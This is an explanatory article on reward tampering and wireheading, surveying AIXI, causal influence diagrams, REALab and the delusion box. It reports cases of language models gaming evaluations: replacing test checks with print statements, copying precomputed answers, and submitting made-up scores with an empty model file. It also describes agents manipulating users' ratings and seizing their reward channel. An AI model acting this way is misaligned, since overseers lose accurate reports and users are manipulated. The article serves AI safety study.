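# Reward Tampering and Wireheading: Agents That Corrupt Their Own Reward

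## What wireheading is and where the idea came from

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of a reward system by the animal, person or machine whose behaviour the system is meant to guide. The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner published experiments in which rats could press a lever to send a small current through an electrode implanted in a brain area responsible for reward. The rats kept pressing. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), traces the word "wirehead" to this work. He also says that the rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. Those details deserve some caution, since he takes the claim about the grid from a much later account and gives no source for the deaths.

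Many artificial agents also learn from a reward signal, and Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares them to the rat. The rat pushes a bar, which sends current to the reward centre of its brain. The artificial agent takes some action that raises the reward it observes, whether or not anything good has happened in the world. Hibbard limits the exact analogy to agents with a reward signal, because other designs contain nothing that corresponds to the wire. Olds and Milner installed the electrode and the lever, so the rat only had to press the lever. Designers don't normally give an agent such a lever, so the worry concerns agents capable enough to find or build one in the equipment that delivers their reward.

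Researchers now often call wireheading "reward tampering", meaning that an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its own reward. This differs from a more familiar failure, in which an agent exploits a poorly written reward function without interfering with that process.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward instead of by instruction. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes this process in a very general form. In each cycle, an agent outputs an action, and its environment returns an input consisting of an ordinary observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything that has happened so far. The best policy is defined as the one that collects the largest total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ, over a lifetime of m cycles, or the largest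 expected total where chance plays a part.

Much practical work uses a simpler version, the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. A designer lists the possible states and actions, the probability of starting in each state, and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. The designer also chooses a reward function, which assigns a number to every pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

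Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot whose owner wants a clean floor. The designers fit it with a dirt sensor and program it to receive one point for every minute in which the sensor registers no dirt. The robot can earn points by cleaning or by dropping a cloth over the sensor, which is quicker and works in every room. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, whatever produced it. With the cloth on the sensor, this is one point a minute. The intended reward is the number the designers would assign to what actually happened, which is zero if the kitchen is still filthy. The robot maximises only the sum of its observed rewards.

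How a robot might learn to cover its sensor depends on the kind of agent it is. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish model-free agents, which learn only an estimate of the reward to expect from each available action, from model-based agents, which maintain an explicit model of the environment and plan with it. A model-free robot would first have to block the sensor by accident, perhaps by driving under a curtain. The points that followed would raise its estimate for driving under curtains, so it would do so more often. A model-based robot with a good enough model could predict the effect of covering its sensor without having tried it. Everitt and Hutter regard an agent that short-circuits its reward signal as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it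 becomes a target.

Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward function both to evaluate how well the agent did the task and to provide the feedback it learns from, which hides the gap between the two. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, separates them. In a simulator, the same line of code can do both jobs. Outside the simulator, the standard of evaluation is part of the task and no action can change it, but feedback has to reach the agent through something physical.

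### Two pictures of the reward channel

Whether an agent can wirehead depends on where the model places the reward channel. In the Cartesian picture, named after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, the agent is outside the world it acts on. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier that only sensory and action bits can cross.

Hutter's formal model has such a barrier in its definition. He represents the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine has a work tape that the other cannot access. They also share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on the first, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the second. The agent can read the second tape but cannot write on it.

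A chess program that trains against itself gets a point for checkmate, and no legal move alters the code that awards the point. The program comes close to meeting what Kumar and colleagues call the secure feedback assumption, which is that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one.

In the embedded picture, the agent, its sensors, the computer that calculates the reward, the cable that carries it and the supervisor who enters the rating are all physical parts of one world, and the agent's actions can in principle reach any of them. This is part of a wider subject that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*. Everitt and Hutter model embedding by adding one link to the usual causal diagram, so that the state and the agent's action at one step can alter the agent's own policy at the next. That link may let an intelligent agent modify its own reward function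 indirectly, through the environment.

Wireheading requires an action that raises the observed reward by acting on the reward process instead of the task. No such action exists in a model with secure feedback, because the agent always receives the reward that the reward function computes, though it can still exploit a badly written reward function. When the model treats the reward process as part of the world, some actions may change the reward the agent receives, but the agent may not find them or gain from them.

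However, the private tapes in Hutter's model protect the reward less than they seem to. If a human teacher within the environment decides the reward that arrives on the shared tape, the agent can influence the teacher even though it can't alter the tape. The reward is secure only if whoever decides it is also protected from the agent.

Kumar and colleagues give the embedded picture a mathematical form, which they call a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. It keeps the ordinary process, including a true reward function that describes the intended task, and adds a corruption function c. At each step the agent may put a query to a feedback provider, who produces the true feedback. The agent receives only

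observed feedback = c(next state, query, true feedback).

The Cartesian picture is the special case in which c always returns the true feedback unchanged. If c's output depends on the state, an agent that can change the state can change the feedback it receives on its performance.

They also built a simulated world on this plan. In one task the agent moves through a three-dimensional room and collects apples. Its reward is stored in the room as the distance between two blocks, rather than sent through a hidden channel. The feedback provider writes a value by placing one of them, the offset block, at a set distance from the original position of the other, the base block. The agent reads the value from the blocks' current positions, and it can push or throw the blocks like any other object.

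Pushing the base block corrupts the reward for longer than pushing the offset block. Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the provider writes a reward of 1 by placing the offset block at position 1. An agent that pushes the offset block to position 6 reads a reward of 6, but only until the provider next writes. An agent that instead pushes the base block to position −5 also reads 6, and every later reading will be 5 too high. The simulator keeps the true score in its internal state, which no push can alter, so experimenters can compare what the agent earned with what it observed.

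The blocks represent people as much as hardware. The report's main example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It might get the user addicted to games, because an addicted person's preferences are easier to predict and so easier to satisfy. The ratings would go up, even though the user might never have agreed to the change beforehand. Kumar and colleagues expect feedback that the agent can influence to become the norm in important applications, particularly where people provide the feedback.

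### From the rat to the machine

Larry Niven brought wireheads into science fiction with stories about people addicted to an electric current in the brain. Yampolskiy's survey gives two historical examples of wireheading in machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules of thumb and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it inert in the morning. It had changed its standards of judgment so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

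In the other case, a rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Its own rating then rose as if it had helped create them. Both cases are anecdotes about one old program, and Eurisko was not a modern reinforcement learner. This case is still a clear example of wireheading, because the rule earned its rating purely by falsifying the record of credit. Lenat responded by moving the scoring code out of the part of the program that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but to fail for superintelligent ones, which could break the protection or reach the code through a third party.

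The argument took a more general form when Hutter published AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power. In April 2002 he invited comments on a mailing list, and Wei Dai (2002) replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*. Dai pointed out that in Hutter's model the agent's real goals are in the environment, in the algorithm that evaluates its decisions. Unless that evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit its weaknesses and collect reward without accomplishing anything, much as drug abusers do. Assuming a clever enough evaluator only moves the problem elsewhere. Dai suggested that the evaluation should be part of the agent and should concern the state of the world, not just the information the agent receives. He argued that otherwise nobody could explain why people care about what happens after they die. He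 thought such an evaluation would be very hard to formalise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with AI researchers on mailing lists in those years, also thought that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, after which its users could no longer train it through that channel.

Hutter discussed this problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and the same passage appears in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and that where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI may hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought AIXI would probably resist, because hacking its feedback is unlikely to help its long-term survival, and he compared it to the many people who avoid hard drugs because of the later effects. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward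 Generator Corruption*, Hibbard credits Hutter with discussing the possibility.

Hutter's comparison with drugs is reassuring only if seizing the reward shortens the time in which the agent can collect it, because AIXI maximises reward and survival matters to it only as a means to more reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes an agent that could first neutralise everyone able to threaten it, then set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its life. The paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work for this scenario. It also cites Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) to support the claim that an agent built to maximise reward behaves correctly when it hijacks the reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already given a formal counterpart to the informal argument in 2011. According to Hibbard's summary, they showed that reinforcement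 learning agents will choose to wirehead when they have a device for altering their own observations.

The term "wireheading" came to be used more loosely even as the theory became more exact. Yampolskiy, drawing on Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work, applies it to counterfeiters, students who hack into school computers to change their grades, and companies that pay for favourable reviews, all of whom obtain a token of work without doing the work. He also includes sex with contraception, on the grounds that evolution linked pleasure to reproduction and people have separated the two. A term that covers all these cases as well as a rat with an electrode in its brain is of limited use for proving theorems about which agents will wirehead.

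That may be part of why the vocabulary changed. Everitt and Hutter still used "wireheading" in their 2018 report, but their 2019 report, which supersedes it, has "reward tampering" in its title. A year later, Kumar and colleagues used "tampering" as the general term, including both wireheading and interference with a supervisor's off-switch. They concede that tampering is hard to define precisely, even though particular cases may seem clear.

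## The routes by which an agent can corrupt its reward

The cleaning robot receives its point at the end of a chain of physical events. Its sensor produces a reading of the kitchen floor. A program, the implemented reward function, computes a number from the reading. The robot's computer stores the number in memory, where the learning algorithm reads it to adjust the robot's behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes much the same sequence for systems whose developers have turned human feedback into a reward function. If the owner also rates the cleaning and the manufacturer retrains the program on those ratings, the ratings are part of the chain too.

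The robot could interfere at any of these points. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reward-function tampering from input tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function when it changes the implemented function, the function's output or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the function unchanged but falsifies its information about the world, as the robot does when it drops a cloth over its sensor.

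A bug in some versions of Super Mario shows how an agent might reach its reward function's code or output. A player can run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. The bug is real, but an agent that uses it to give itself the highest possible score is so far hypothetical. Language models that learn to write programs are a more current case, because their reward often comes from tests. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gave a model write access to the environment that scored its code, but did not prompt the model to use it. The model replaced the checks in the test function with print statements, so that any program would pass. The paper does not claim that ordinary coding systems are open in this way.

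Designers often find it hard to write a good reward function by hand, so they train one on human feedback, which gives the agent something else to corrupt. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum. The agent ends up with a new reward function, as in the Super Mario case, but here it uses the channel its designers built for corrections.

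One example of input tampering is a self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving. The reward function works as written, but the position it receives is false.

Something similar may have happened in a test of language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds for models to play as text. In one of them, Tomato Watering, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini observed an average reward of 13.26, but its hidden score for the intended task was 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao call this "consistent with exploiting the observation channel". Their caution is warranted, because a gap between two scores doesn't show what the model was trying to do, and their prompts never told the models the objective. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both measures.

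An agent can only take these routes if it acts in the same environment that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore model agents that keep learning after deployment, and only expect their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a system with no chance to tamper during training may later reinterpret its past rewards as coming from a particular mechanism, and behave very differently once it can take control of that mechanism. It compares such a system to a bear that has learned to do tricks for fish and then realizes that the fish are in the trainer's hand.

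### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which of these routes an agent has any reason to take. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) had already used them to compare proposed designs for safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

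A causal influence diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. A square node is a decision by the agent. A diamond is a utility, one of the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. A circle is anything else that can vary, such as the state of the floor. A solid arrow means that one thing causally influences another. Dotted arrows always end at a decision and show what the agent knows when it decides, which is the only information it can base the decision on.

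For the cleaning robot, solid arrows run from its action to the state of the floor, from the floor to the sensor reading, and from the reading to the reward. If the robot can cover the sensor, another solid arrow runs directly from the action to the reading.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the observed reward. Causes only work in the direction of the arrows in a causal diagram, so influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. A robot's sensor reading lies on such a path. Tomorrow's weather does not, because the robot can't change it. Motor noise doesn't either if no reward depends on it, though the robot may still make a lot of noise as a side effect.

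If every path from X to a utility passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make X more informative about something else. For example, a robot might switch on a lamp so that its navigation camera shows more of the room.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a version of the path rule for diagrams with a single decision, which can also be the choice of a whole policy. Let D be the decision, U the total utility and X another node. Suppose that X alone responds as if the agent had chosen d, while everything else stays as it is under an optimal policy. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what it knows when it decides,

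E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy. Their theorem is that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path D → … → X → … → U. "Admits" is a technical term here. It means that at least one way of filling in the probabilities and functions behind the arrows produces the incentive.

A diagram can rule out an incentive, because without a path no choice of numbers can create one. It cannot prove that an incentive exists, because a path means only that some numbers would create one, and the actual numbers may not. Suppose that covering the dirt sensor with the cloth trips an alarm that stops the scoring. The diagram still has its arrow from action to sensor reading and its path to the reward, but the robot gains nothing by covering the sensor.

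Everitt, Carey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a system that recommends posts to a user and maximises clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. The user's later opinions therefore lie on a path from decision to utility, so the system may have reason to change them. It might do so with posts that stir up strong emotion, because an emotional user may be easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but they are not on such a path, because the system cannot change past opinions.

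The method can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it depends on getting the causal arrows right. It also assumes that treating a system as an agent that maximises some utility is a good way to predict its behaviour. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call this utility "a kind of fiction", most obviously when a system has finished training and no longer receives reward. They think the fiction is still useful, because such a system acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training.

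### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through their theory in a small grid world. The agent moves around the grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In the simplest version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent can't alter that rule, so its actions can affect its reward only by changing the state of the grid.

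The second version makes the reward function part of the grid. It has two parameters, one for each kind of object, and the agent observes

reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile. When the agent steps on one of these tiles, its parameter switches to the other value. When the agent visits a separate user tile, the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The values start out reversed, so the implemented reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds.

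The agent starts in the top row with a wall on its right and the user directly below. It can leave through the user tile, which corrects the mistake, or go around along the left edge of the grid, near the parameter tiles. The designers intend it to go through the user tile, avoid the parameter tiles and then collect diamonds.

A standard reinforcement learning agent instead sets both reward parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. One rock and one diamond in the goal area are then worth 2 at each step. They are worth 0 under the initial parameters (+1 for rocks, −1 for diamonds), and still 0 after the user's correction, which swaps the signs. Because the rock parameter starts at +1, the agent only needs to visit the diamond tile once and then keep away from the user, who would set the rock parameter to −1.

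Two paths in the diagram correspond to these two ways of earning reward. Write A₁ for the agent's first action, S₂ for the state that follows, Θ₂ for the reward parameters at that point and R₂ for the reward. The designers want the agent to work through

A₁ → S₂ → R₂,

because the user benefits from diamonds in the goal area. The agent can also work through

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂,

which benefits the user only if the new parameters happen to be the right ones. Everitt and colleagues conclude from the second path that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The diagram alone could not support a stronger claim. They mention an exception, a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state, which the agent has no reason to change. In the grid world they can go further, because they have specified what every tile does.

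A third version leaves the reward function alone and lets the agent corrupt what the function sees. The agent and the reward function now share a partial view of the grid, four tiles above and to the right of the agent, and the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view and another adds a fake rock. The fakes work like little pictures taped to the camera lens, and they move with the agent. An attempt to add a fifth picture clears them all. The agent earns the most by visiting the fake-diamond tile until all four places in its view are full and then walking to the goal area. It has moved no diamonds. If Θ₂ᴼ stands for the rule that turns the state into an observation O₂, the path is

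A₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → O₂ → R₂.

Sharing a camera with the reward function gives the agent some reason not to put pictures over the lens, since it could then no longer see where it is going. The incentive to tamper is stronger when the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can cover that camera without blocking its own view.

The agent can also influence its reward through feedback. In Everitt, Kumar and colleagues' diagram of reward modelling, a person gives feedback D₁ on the agent's actions, the feedback trains a reward model, and the model computes later rewards. This creates a path from the agent's decision to its utility, A₁ → D₁ → R₂. Later sections describe designs that cut some of these paths by defining utility on the world instead of the reward signal, judging the future with the current reward function, or making reward learning impossible for the agent to steer.

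### Where influence becomes tampering

In any system that learns from ratings of its own behaviour, the agent's actions affect its reward through the feedback they prompt, and most of this influence is harmless. An agent that steps on the user tile changes its reward parameters, as does one that steps on the parameter tiles, but visiting the user produces the correction the designers hoped for.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish legitimate influence on the reward function from tampering by what the user assumes. The user assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that under those conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail. In the grid world, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk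 around the user and doesn't visit the parameter tiles. Asking for the correction is therefore legitimate. Avoiding the user counts as tampering, even if the agent never touches a parameter, because it leaves the wrong reward function in place.

An ordinary Markov decision process cannot capture this distinction because it does not represent what the designers assumed. If the modeller includes the parameter values in the state, the second grid world becomes an ordinary decision process in which every move earns the same reward as before. That process could also describe a puzzle game in which a good player flips the switches before collecting the objects. Whether those moves count as tampering depends only on what the designers meant the tiles to be.

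A reward function works only if its input bears some relation to the features of the world that matter for the task, such as the number of diamonds in the goal area. In input tampering, the agent pushes this relation outside the range of variation that the designers intended.

The range is necessary because ordinary behaviour also changes the relation. When a robot turns its head, its camera stops showing the goal area, and the reward function no longer receives information about the diamonds. Designers who fit a camera to a moving head expect this, so it falls within the range. The case would be less clear if the robot learned that it got more reward by never facing the dirt, and designers would have to say how much looking away they had allowed for.

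A picture held in front of the camera is hard to classify as tampering because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The picture is part of the world too, so the observation relates to the full state of the world just as it did before. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the features that matter for the task, not by the full state. Under this definition the agent has tampered, because the image no longer depends on where the diamonds are. Everitt and colleagues admit that their account of these relations is somewhat loose.

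Persuading the user is even harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and the intended task is to provide useful content, they say that present-day systems already tamper with their reward process. But an assistant that politely points out a factual mistake in a user's rating also changes its own feedback, and few people would object. The definition separates these cases only if the designers assumed something like "ratings reflect the user's considered judgement". If they assumed only that users would give honest ratings, flattery doesn't break that condition, because a flattered user may still be honest. Two people could correctly apply the definition to the same conversation and still disagree. The definition is precise in a grid world, where the conditions are explicit, but much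 less precise when the reward process includes a person's mind.

Tampering also differs from gaming an intact reward function. The standard example of gaming is a boat-racing program that kept circling one spot to collect the same reward and never reached the finish line. The program didn't alter its scoring, which its designers had chosen poorly. A better score would have solved that problem, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can overwrite its reward function.

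The distinction is less sharp for input tampering, which Everitt and colleagues describe as a form of gaming. When an agent gets reward for a fake diamond, the original reward function is still running as written. In principle, a better function could detect the fake from the agent's past actions and withhold the reward. No such remedy works in general for reward-function tampering, because the original function cannot penalise the agent once another function has replaced it.

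### Other ways to draw the map

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) divides the routes more finely. It starts with AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent, and moves the agent's parts into the world a few at a time. The agent can then corrupt the reward signal, the reward function, the observation signal or the function that produces observations. If the reward depends on what the agent believes, it can also corrupt that belief or the procedure that updates it.

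An agent gains from corrupting its observations only if its reward depends on them. In the first causal diagrams that Majha and her co-authors present, reward depends directly on the state, so false observations earn nothing. In practice the reward function would have to work from observations, and both observation routes could then affect reward. Rewarding the agent for its beliefs closes some routes and opens others. A robot rewarded for believing the floor is clean gains nothing by closing its eyes if it updates its beliefs properly, but it might find where the belief is stored in memory and edit it. Majha and her co-authors leave open whether perfect Bayesian updating, the textbook rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, would remove this incentive.

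The experimenters tested the four routes through signals and functions in AIXIjs, an open-source simulator that runs an approximation of AIXI in small grids. Each grid contained a blue tile that corrupted one component when the agent stepped on it. In the reward-signal test, which the simulator already included, the tile raised the reward to about 10¹⁶. The agents didn't always find the opportunity, but they took it consistently when allowed to plan far enough ahead. The tests confirm that a planner will use such an option when it can foresee the result. Because the experimenters had put the tile there, the tests provide little evidence about how hard it would be for a real agent to discover such an option.

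Majha and colleagues also propose a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so anyone with the diagram can apply it. A dualistic agent's actions directly affect only the state of the world. An embedded agent wireheads when it acts on any other node, and it is "wirehead-vulnerable" if this access leads it to behave differently from a dualistic agent. However, the user tile in the rocks-and-diamonds world changes the reward function, so an agent that seeks the correction would count as wireheading. Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may wrongly include some desirable cases in which an agent fixes a human mistake.

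Everitt and colleagues conjecture that, besides reward tampering, an agent's goals can conflict with its designer's only through specification gaming, their term for exploiting a badly designed reward function. That seems too strong, because training may produce a model that itself optimises for something other than the reward, a problem they mention but do not address.

The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves "wireheading" for direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the memory register that holds the reward. It also relates the routes to the two pictures of the reward channel in the previous section. An agent has to be part of the world to change its reward function or its reward signal. Input tampering can arise even when the agent is not part of the world, wherever two different states produce the same observation and the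 reward function therefore can't distinguish them.

| What the agent exploits or alters | Everitt and colleagues | Majha and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an intact reward function | Gaming | Specification gaming | Specification gaming |
| Information the function receives | Input tampering | Observation signal or observation function | Input tampering |
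| The function itself | Reward-function tampering | Reward function | Reward-function tampering |
| The number the function puts out | Reward-function tampering | Reward signal | Wireheading |
| Feedback that trains the function | Reward-function tampering | Not covered, since no human takes part | Not listed |

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call an action task-focused if it affects observations only through the state of the world. An agent wireheads when it chooses an action that is not task-focused in order to exploit how observations are produced. In their simplest case, a model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward, so it can give itself the top grade regardless of what it wrote.

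Wireheading provably beats doing the task under three assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, some wireheading action is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, and no task-focused action yields more than r on average, where r is below 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that wireheads at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does the task for one step and then behaves optimally collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive, so the agent always prefers to wirehead. The proof is sound, but the result depends mostly on assuming that an action giving the maximum reward is always available and never fails. A model that grades itself has such an action, while a robot that has to find a cloth first does not.

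Taken literally, this definition would also count covering the sensor with a cloth as task-focused, because the cloth is then part of the state of the world and the reading depends on that state alone. The picture in front of the camera raises the same problem. A modeller can avoid it by leaving the sensor out of the state, but must then decide what belongs to the task and what belongs to the measuring equipment.

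Definitions of reward tampering also differ on motive. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) defines reward tampering as manipulating the reward process in order to gain reward. It uses a separate term, "alignment tampering", for cases in which training on human feedback reinforces an unwanted bias, such as promoting a brand, and says this can happen without the model being aware of its training. The definition by intended conditions does not mention motive, so it would seem to cover any case in which a model's outputs distort the feedback in a way the designers assumed would not happen, whether or not the model gains any reward.

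*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) defines tampering so that a program can detect it in logs. Thaman tested language models in a closed environment with files and tools, and counted as tampering any change to code or state that matters for the evaluation, such as editing a verifier, rewriting a scoring script or writing to a protected path. In effect, the protected paths are intended conditions that a machine can check. Other exploits have their own categories. When OpenAI's o3 copied answers from a precomputed file it had found, Thaman classified this as leakage because the model had read something it should not have used but had not altered anything.

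A run by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is harder to classify. It was asked to train a machine learning model and report that model's performance. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible scores and submitted them with an empty model file. Thaman classifies this as "sequence manipulation", his term for skipping required steps, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not alter the checking code. It looks more like input tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, since the scores that reached the checker did not come from a trained model.

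## Universal learning agents and the delusion box

Africa and Ting's proof that wireheading beats honest work assumes that the agent always has a wireheading action. A learning agent would first have to discover that action. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which agents would corrupt their own inputs once they learned they could. They modelled these agents on AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward maximiser.

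### AIXI

AIXI models its environment as a computer program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. Because the program is unknown, AIXI starts by considering all of them and gives a program q that is |q| bits long the weight 2^−|q|, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program. These weights, assigned before any evidence, are called a prior. They favour simple environments but give some weight to every environment that a computer could simulate. After each cycle, AIXI discards the programs that would have returned something other than what it received.

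Suppose AIXI has pressed a button three times and received a reward each time. A program that rewards every press fits this evidence, and so does one that rewards only the first three. But the second program needs extra bits to specify when the rewards stop, so AIXI gives it less weight and expects a fourth press to be rewarded.

To choose an action, AIXI considers every observation that might follow, every action it could take next, and so on. It averages over the observations according to their probability and assumes that it will make the best choice at each of its own turns. In Ring and Orseau's notation, h is the history so far, a an action and o an observation:

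v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) × u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The first line gives the value of an action and the second the value of a history. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Its beliefs are ρ, and its utility function u assigns a number to each history. The horizon function w determines how much the utility at step |h| counts for an agent now at step t. In AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward. Changing u and w in these formulas produces an equally capable agent with a different aim.

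No computer can run AIXI, because it weights each environment mainly by the length of its shortest program, and that length is incomputable, as *AIXIjs* (2017) notes. The web version of *AIXIjs* describes AIXI and its variants as attempts to say what rational behaviour would be if computation weren't an issue. Ring and Orseau consider incomputable agents useful for discussing the limits of computable ones, because only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. If AIXI corrupts its reward, the cause can't be a lack of intelligence, and faster hardware won't fix it. AIXI is less informative about what a real agent will do, since a real agent may never find the same strategies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the framework, defining a universal Bayesian agent as one that acts optimally in a weighted mixture of all the environments in some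 class.

AIXI has limits even with unlimited computation. *AIXIjs* presents a theorem that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring and keeps earning less than it could. Another theorem shows that a prior can be bad even if it gives weight to every environment. For any computable routine, some such prior makes the agent follow that routine for as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from it. An agent with such a prior could have a device for corrupting its reward nearby and never try it.

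### A box that rewrites observations

Ring and Orseau call their device a delusion box. They divide the agent's environment into an inner environment, where the agent's task is, and the box, which lies between the inner environment and the agent. At step t the inner environment produces an observation oᵉₜ. The box applies a function dₜ to it, and the agent receives

oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ).

The agent writes the box's function itself. Each action has two parts, aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩, where dₜ is a program for the box and aᵉₜ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first the box runs the identity function, which returns every observation unchanged.

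Kumar and colleagues' corruption function is fixed, but an agent with a delusion box can choose a new function at every step. The reward also passes through the box as part of the observation, so the agent can use the box to put a picture in front of its camera or to overwrite its reward.

The box always works, and the inner environment cannot read the program that the agent sends to the box. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a box as probable as their arguments require. That is a substantial assumption, since AIXI can stop exploring too early. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than the more rigorous theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can.

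They compare four agents, which differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of a history h | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All of them, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
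| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so higher when fewer environments still fit the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

### Three agents that use the box

The reward-maximising agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on the probability p it assigns to the box existing. Let r be the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. All values here are averages per step.

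If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 whenever the box exists. A failed attempt earns at least 0, so trying is worth at least p. If it works honestly, it gets r when the box exists. When there is no box, Ring and Orseau allow honest work the highest conceivable reward, 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − r).

The agent is certain to prefer the box once p > 1 − p(1 − r), which rearranges to

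p > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 2/3 at r = 0.5. It rises to about 0.91 at r = 0.9, because an agent that already earns nearly the maximum reward has little to gain from the box. At r = 1 the threshold is 1, and under this argument the agent has no reason to use the box.

These thresholds are upper limits, because the assumptions behind the calculation all favour honest work. Suppose instead that honest work earns r whether or not the box exists, and that the agent can keep working while it tries the box. Trying the box is then worth p + (1 − p)r. If r is below 1, this exceeds r for any p above zero, so the agent would try the box even if it thought the box very unlikely to exist.

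The reward maximiser needs to change only one number in each observation. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. They also argue that if the environment could alter the agent's code, the reward maximiser would come to behave like an agent that tries only to survive.

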